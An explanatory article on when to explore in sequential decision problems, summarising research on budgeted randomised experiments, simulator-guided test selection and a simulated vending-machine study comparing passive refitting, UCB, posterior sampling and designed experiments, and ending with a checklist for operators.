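The single shop should test only if it has a fairly strong suspicion, while the chain should test on a slight one. The trials lose 250 in both cases, but the chain can use the result in all its shops.

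The losses in the table include those from false alarms. If the chain wrongly switches to the larger order, it loses 10,000 on the first day, sees average earnings of about 40 per shop, and switches back. If it misses a rise, it loses 10,000 a day until the end, because the usual order keeps selling out and the chain never sees how much more it could have sold. The ten rooms have the same asymmetry, since an agent that overrates the last room visits it and can correct the mistake, while an agent that underrates it stays away.

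The usual 5% limit on false alarms may therefore be too strict here. With the same 25 trials, the chain could accept a 20% chance of a false alarm and have about a 95% chance of detecting a rise in demand. It would lose 1,500 more on average if nothing has changed and gain about 148,000 more if demand has risen.

### Experiments on a sample of units

Parikh and colleagues call each shop or machine a unit. In their framework, an operator reviews the system at set times and may then declare an experiment. Before it starts, the operator decides which units take part, for how long, and which actions to test. The chosen units get one of the tested actions at random, and the others stay on the current policy.

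Each experiment has a simulated price. The operator runs the current model forward twice, once with the experiment and once without, and takes the difference in total reward. The experiments admitted at one review may not exceed a budget C. Parikh and colleagues use this budget to put four strategies on one scale:

| Budget | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Zero, with no refitting | Keep the simulator's original policy |
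| Zero, with regular refitting | Passive adaptation |
| Finite | Experiment |
| Unlimited | Explore with all units |

An exploring strategy such as UCB or posterior sampling changes the policy of every unit, so any unit may depart from the apparently best action at any time, and these departures may continue indefinitely. An operator who runs an experiment instead knows in advance which units will take unusual actions and when they will return to normal. Choosing the trials by lottery also avoids the bias that arises when past results influence the choice, so the operator can average a tested action's outcomes without reweighting them.

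The budget limits the loss the model predicts, which may differ from the real loss. If the model predicts that a larger order will lose 2 when it really loses 10, a budget of 100 allows 50 trials, which lose 500. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss is at most C plus the number of tested units times a term that grows with the model's errors. That term is zero if the simulator was accurate and nothing has changed since. The bound is therefore tightest when exploration has nothing to find, which is when the operator most wants protection. It also applies to each review separately, so an operator who reviews the system monthly could lose up to 12C in a year.

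A test may also gain nothing, even when the world has changed. Parikh and colleagues compare it with passive refitting in a group of n similar units and find two cases where it helps. In the first, on-policy data leave the best action undetermined and the refitted model settles on a worse one. If the test's data settle the question, the gain is at least

n × (time remaining) × (advantage of the better policy per unit and period) − a constant times n.

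Sometimes on-policy data would eventually reveal the best action, but the world keeps changing and the refitted model lags behind. Deliberate exploration then helps only by letting the operator switch to that action sooner. If the same policy is best under every model consistent with the existing data, and the world has stopped changing, exploration gains the operator nothing.

### Choosing what to test

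In May, Parikh and colleagues proposed Fisher-SEP, a method for choosing where to experiment. Fisher information is a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. In the October version, SEP stands for "simulator-aided experimentation". The method picks a target policy and chooses the visits that most reduce uncertainty about that policy's value.

Suppose the target policy would place order A on 90% of days and order B on 10%. Its value is 0.9a + 0.1b, where a and b are the average earnings of the two orders. If the retailer's uncertainty about a has a variance of 0.01 and the uncertainty about b has a variance of 1, and the two are independent, the variance of the policy's value is

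0.9² × 0.01 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.0181.

If the noise in a single result also has a variance of 1, one more trial of A lowers this by about 0.00008 and one trial of B lowers it by 0.005. A trial of B is therefore about 60 times as informative, although the target policy rarely uses B. If the policy used B on only one day in a thousand, a trial of A would be more informative, even though the retailer knows far less about B. A bonus based only on the number of visits would favour B in both cases.

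The value of exploring depends heavily on the target policy. If the ten-room agent's target is "leave at once", a visit to the last room has no value, because that policy never goes there. The target has to be "walk to the end" for that visit to count. Reducing uncertainty about a policy's value also doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the retailer is already sure that the target policy earns between 20 and 30 more than the current one, narrowing that range changes nothing. The October method instead scores a candidate test by how much total reward it would add over a planning period in the simulator.

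In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a simulator to train a set of exploratory policies meant to bring a robot to informative states in the real world. There the robot adds simple random exploration and fits its estimates by least squares. The usual practice in robotics is to train a policy in a simulator and then deploy it, which may fail if the simulator is wrong.

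The ten-room building suggests why this can work. A simulator with the wrong reward for the last room may still have the right floor plan. Its best policy, leaving at once, would never reach that room, but it can also supply ten policies, one for walking to each room. An agent that picks one of these at random each episode reaches the last room once every ten episodes on average, compared with once every 1,024 if it picks each action uniformly at random.

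Wagenmaker and colleagues prove their result for low-rank Markov decision processes, in which a small number of features determine how states follow one another. The amount of real-world data the method needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They show this is an exponential improvement over deploying the simulator's policy directly and over learning without a simulator. They also report substantial gains on several realistic robot simulators and on a real robot.

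The theorem bounds the amount of data but not the reward lost while collecting it. That is acceptable for a robot that practises in a laboratory, but may not be for a retailer. The two approaches could be combined by using exploratory policies from the simulator to choose the routes and a budget to limit how many units follow them.

### The October vending study

Parikh and colleagues compared passive refitting, exploration and experiments in a simulated vending-machine business. They chose how demand would change and what errors the operator's simulator would have, so the size of the gains can't be applied to a real company. The business had 999 machines in a three-by-three grid of zones and ran for 1,024 days. Each day, every machine received one of six order quantities. Demand at each machine was low, medium or high, and the operator's simulator was built with the correct pre-study frequency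 of each level.

The researchers varied four things:

- **The cost of a mistake.** Unsold items either stayed saleable for four more days, or for only one day with higher disposal and storage costs.
- **How many machines changed.** The shift affected either two corner zones or, in addition, the seven others.
- **How visible the change was.** In one corner demand fell, and this appeared in ordinary sales. In the other it rose above what the machines stocked, which ordinary sales couldn't reveal. The share of the shift in the first corner ranged from zero to all of it.
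- **Speed.** Half of the shift took between 2 and about 230 days.

This gave 100 simulated worlds, plus others in which nothing changed. The passive strategy re-estimated the shares of low, medium and high demand every day, using only sales from the orders it had already chosen. The experimenting strategy reviewed the system every 28 days. Its budget at each review was enough for a one-day test of all six order quantities in three zones. It counted each test result as eight ordinary observations.

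When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the simulator's original policy by more than 0.6% if few machines changed or 4% if many did, because that policy already stocked the machines close to capacity. The table shows the results for expensive mistakes, as a gain or loss relative to the original policy. The first two columns are medians over five speeds, for shifts that couldn't be detected from the original policy's sales.

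| Strategy | Many machines change | Few machines change | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive refitting | +51% | +16% | +0.7% |
| UCB | +35% | −5% | −26% |
| Posterior sampling | +50% | −42% | −95% |
| Designed experiment | +72% | +11% | −1.1% |

In the first column, the experiment's median is 21 points above that of passive refitting, which overstates its usual lead. It led by 21% at one speed, 10% at another, and at most 5% at the other three. The large leads occurred at moderate speeds, where the refitted model lagged behind the change. Across all 25 worlds with many changing machines and large penalties for mistakes, an experimenting strategy had the highest value in 16 and posterior sampling in 8. Nine of the 25 were ties within 2%. At the two slowest speeds, posterior sampling beat the experiment when the whole corner shift was hidden.

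In the second column, passive refitting outperforms every strategy that paid for data. The sales data didn't fully determine the shares of low, medium and high demand, but every set of shares that fit the data led to the same orders. Experimenting could therefore only add cost, and two of the three tests were in zones that hadn't changed.

Better analysis would have helped more than either. To reduce the data it needed, the passive strategy borrowed sales figures from neighbouring zones at half weight. When few machines changed, this mixed in data from zones where demand was the same as before. Without borrowing, its median gain rose from 16% to 33%, with no increase in lost sales.

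### Losses when nothing has changed

When nothing had changed, UCB lost 16% to 30% of the original policy's value and posterior sampling lost 87% to 96%. Except at the slowest speed setting, the experiment earned about 2% less than passive refitting, close to the 1.4% to 1.8% the simulator predicted for its tests. Passive refitting's small gain in the last column of the table shows that the simulator wasn't perfectly accurate even then, since no strategy can beat the policy of a correct simulator.

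These figures probably overstate how badly exploration does in general. Each exploring strategy ran with one setting throughout, and the researchers chose UCB's bonus and memory rate in worlds where mistakes did little harm. But they chose some of the experiment's settings separately for each combination of cost and breadth, using nine of the 25 worlds on which they then evaluated it. An exploring strategy tuned for more harmful mistakes might lose much less, though its losses would still have no limit unless the operator added one.

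Parikh and colleagues also checked how often a small company operating 27 machines would go bankrupt. The company started with 30 days' average profit, paid a daily fee of 90% of the average daily profit, and failed after ten days in a row with a negative balance. When mistakes were expensive and few machines changed, it went bankrupt in 86% of runs with UCB, 41% with posterior sampling, 12% with the experiment and 7% with passive refitting. When many machines changed, it failed in 20% to 26% of runs with each strategy, and the differences were too small to mean much.

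### Small fleets and changes that reverse

Most of the results come from calculations that replace each day's random sales with their expected value. This removes the chance variation that sometimes gets a passive learner out of a poor policy. An earlier round of simulations, with similar strategies, also drew individual sales at random. With 999 machines, the experiment's lead over passive refitting was within 2 points of the calculated figure. With 27 machines, passive refitting often escaped a poor policy by chance, and the experiment's lead fell to between 0.8% and 4.5%.

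A test is also worth more the longer its result stays true, because the operator has more time to use it. With 27 machines, the experiment outperformed passive refitting by 25% after a single lasting change in demand. When demand switched back and forth, the lead fell to 9% with switches every 512 days and 2% with switches every 256 days, and it disappeared with switches every 128 days.

### Random tests did as well

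The October study also checked whether the simulator chose tests well. The experimenting strategy simulated how much reward each possible test would add over the next 128 days and ran those with the best scores. Parikh and colleagues compared this with running tests drawn at random from the same list in whole zones, also chosen at random.

When many machines changed and mistakes were expensive, random tests had a median gain of 72.8% for the hidden shifts, compared with 72.0% for tests chosen by the simulator. Across all 25 worlds, random tests were ahead by more than 2% in six, and the simulator's tests were never ahead by that much. With 27 machines, the simulator's tests were ahead in ten worlds when the researchers used expected sales, but in none when they drew sales at random.

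The simulator still helped decide whether to test at all. With 999 machines and no change, the random tests lost 3.0% and the choices made with the simulator lost 1.1%, because the researchers used it to rule out tests that didn't seem worthwhile. Test size mattered too. When the researchers also randomized the fraction of a zone's machines to test, the median gain fell to 63%.

The October study weakens the May claim that a simulator should be used to choose where to experiment. It doesn't refute that claim, because it ranked tests by simulated gain, not by Fisher-SEP's measure of uncertainty.

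Random tests may have done so well for two reasons. When demand has changed in most zones, almost any zone is worth testing. And a simulator calibrated to old data contains no information about where conditions have since changed. The second reason would also explain why the simulator's choices did no better than random tests when only a few machines changed, although test placement should matter more in that case. The median gain there was 11% for the simulator's choices and 13% for random tests.

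Random placement would do badly in a problem like the ten rooms, where only one location is informative and the agent has to plan a route to it. A simulator with the right floor plan would help greatly there. The October result therefore applies mainly to systems with many similar units, where each test takes only one decision.

### What to check before exploring

The first three checks need only existing records and a model, so they should come before anything that could lose reward.

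1. **Estimate how much an untried action could gain.** If the current policy is already close to the most that any policy could earn, as it was in the vending worlds with cheap mistakes, even a perfect experiment can't recover much.
2. **Find out whether existing data already settle the decision.** The rank condition is one way to do this. If it fails, compute the best action under several different models that all fit the data. If they agree, a test is unnecessary unless the world is still changing. It is also worth checking the refitting method itself, since borrowing from unchanged neighbours halved the gain in one set of vending worlds.
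3. **Check whether the system will try the action anyway.** Varied contexts or ordinary randomness may produce enough visits, but "enough" has to mean within the time available. A visit once in a million episodes rarely helps.
4. **Rule out trials that could do permanent damage.** A loss budget limits average losses and doesn't make a fatal action safe. If one trial could bankrupt the company or injure someone, the operator should look for the answer elsewhere, for example from someone who has already tried the action.
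5. **Compare the price with the possible gain.** The detection-price theorem gives a minimum loss, and a standard power calculation gives a more realistic one. The possible gain depends on how many units can use the result and how long it will stay true. From these the operator can work out how likely a change must be for the test to break even.
6. **Start with a randomised test on a sample.** The operator should fix the units, the dates and the actions in advance, and record the probability of each assignment. If the benefit appears only after several unusual actions in a row, the sampled units have to follow the whole sequence, because separate random choices would almost never complete it. Exploration by all units makes more sense where mistakes are cheap, or where a change is slow and affects most of the system.
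7. **Set a date for the next test.** If the test finds no improvement and the system goes back to its old policy, it again collects no data about the alternative. How soon to look again depends on how fast the world tends to change and on what the last test cost.
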